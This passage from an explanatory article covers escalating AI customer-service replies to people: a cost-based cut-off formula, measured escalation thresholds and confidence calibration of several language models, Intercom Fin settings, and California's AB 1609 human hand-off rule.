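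Lyu and colleagues count a photo as correct whenever a person reviews it, so the extra reviews alone could explain the difference. The trained router's real advantage was using the expensive reasoning version less. A shop should therefore test the AI's stated confidence as a baseline before paying for thousands of labels.

Disagreement between models is another signal that is easy to collect. In the study of code changes, all three language models gave the same label to 521 of the 618 changes, and that label matched the person's 86% of the time. When only two agreed, their label matched 54% of the time. If a person had checked the other 97 changes, nearly half of the checks would have found a mistake. But they would have caught only about 39% of all the mistakes, because all three models agreed on the wrong label in most of the mistakes.

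The invented shop's reviewers find 120 faulty replies a day, which gives it some of the labels it would need to train a router. But all of those replies contain "refund", "warranty" or "guarantee", so a router trained only on them would learn little about faults on other subjects. The random sample of unflagged replies that the shop uses to estimate recall would fill this gap only slowly, because a sample of 1,600 contains only about 16 faults.

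### Why asking a model whether it is sure is not enough

A shop could skip the second model and tell the AI to ask for help whenever it is unsure. The AI must then accurately estimate its chance of being right and correctly judge how high that chance must be to reply without help.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the cut-off that minimizes cost:

cut-off = 1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error)

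The AI should act if its chance of being right is at or above the cut-off, and otherwise ask a person. This is the expected-loss rule in another form. If a check costs $3, the cut-off is 1 − 3/60, or 95%, for an error that costs $60, and 1 − 3/12, or 75%, for an error that costs $12.

They then measured the cut-offs that eight language models use when nobody gives them one. Each model predicted a person's decision, such as whether a hotel guest canceled or a lender approved a loan, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. The prompt included a hint about how reliable the prediction was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A model's implicit cut-off is the reliability at which it passed half of the cases to a person.

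| Model | Implicit cut-off | Error cost that would justify it if a check costs $3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | about $6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | about $7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | about $16 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | about $33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |

A cut-off above 100% means the trend in the model's answers suggests it would escalate more than half of the cases even if it were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its cut-off. The cut-offs for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI, are 38 points apart. A shop that switched from one to the other could see its review queue shrink or grow sharply with no change in policy. None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the exact figures matter less than the spread.

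The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also inaccurate. Without the hints, the models behaved as if they were right 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but their true averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some online comments.

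Better instructions improved models' decisions about when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that an error is four times as bad as asking a person, which means a model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%. They then counted how often each model made the better choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
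| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training helped even more. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the reliability from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on film recommendations, which it had not been trained on.

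But the trained model depended on the hint. When the researchers removed it, the model invented a reliability figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that wrong number. Its share of right choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as four times as bad as asking. In that case the cut-off for acting was 75%, at the bottom of the model's invented range, so the invented figures usually led it to act.

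A shop can teach an AI the calculation or run it in ordinary code, but the calculation needs a true error rate. The AI can't supply one if it can't detect its own mistakes. If the policy text is out of date, the AI will rate a reply that repeats it exactly as certain, even though the reply is wrong. The same is true of "We've sent your refund" if the AI never checked the payment records.

Stated confidence is still useful as one signal among several. Removing it from Bachar and colleagues' second model raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. A shop can also correct it. If reviewers check 300 replies that the AI called 95% certain and find 30 errors, the shop should treat "95%" as 90%. The shop has to repeat this test for each new model, and probably run it separately for refunds and warranties.

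Firms using Intercom can set a rule that tells Fin to ask a person for input on a draft. They also set a threshold, and a higher one makes Fin ask more often. Perrott doesn't explain what the number measures, so a firm would have to find a suitable value by trial. The feature works only with fixed rules, so Fin won't ask if a firm writes "ask a teammate" in a plain-language guideline.

### A legal cost for missing a request for a person

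From January 1, 2027, a missed hand-off could cost a large firm money in California. A new law, AB 1609, will apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), which reproduces the text. During business hours, customers must be able to ask for a person through "commonly understood commands", menu choices or spoken requests. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day. It also may not present its chatbot as human.

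The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) mentions only the $5,000 figure. Only public prosecutors can sue. The 15-minute limit doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. A company meets the good-faith test if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to comply, so a single missed request may not be a violation.

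Under the formula, the cut-off depends heavily on how often missed requests are penalized. Suppose a needless hand-off costs a company $5 in staff time. If one missed request in 1,000 led to a $10,000 penalty, a miss would cost $10 on average, and the router should hand over unless it was at least 50% sure that the customer hadn't asked for a person. If one in 100 led to that penalty, the average cost would be $100 and the cut-off 95%. A company that tuned its router before the law to keep hand-offs low may need to lower its recall target for automation and accept more needless hand-offs.

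Some of Fin's current behavior may need review for the same reason. Fin offers a person instead of handing over if a customer writes only "agent" or "support", or asks for a person straight after Fin's greeting. A firm can also write guidelines that prevent hand-offs, and Fin has followed these more reliably since February 2026, according to Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026). A guideline that kept Fin talking after a clear request for a person could put a large company in breach.

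A short keyword list is useful here. Most customers who want a person use one of a few phrases, such as "human", "real person" or "representative", so the list should have high recall. Some matches will be false alarms, such as a question about the firm's sales representatives, but each causes only one needless hand-off. If the company hands over whenever either the list or the router flags a message, adding the list can only reduce the number of missed requests. The router can still catch requests that use none of the listed phrases, such as "Is anybody actually there?"

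The law covers requests for a person but not wrong answers. A customer who believes a false refund promise has no reason to ask for a person, so neither the router nor the 15-minute limit would help.
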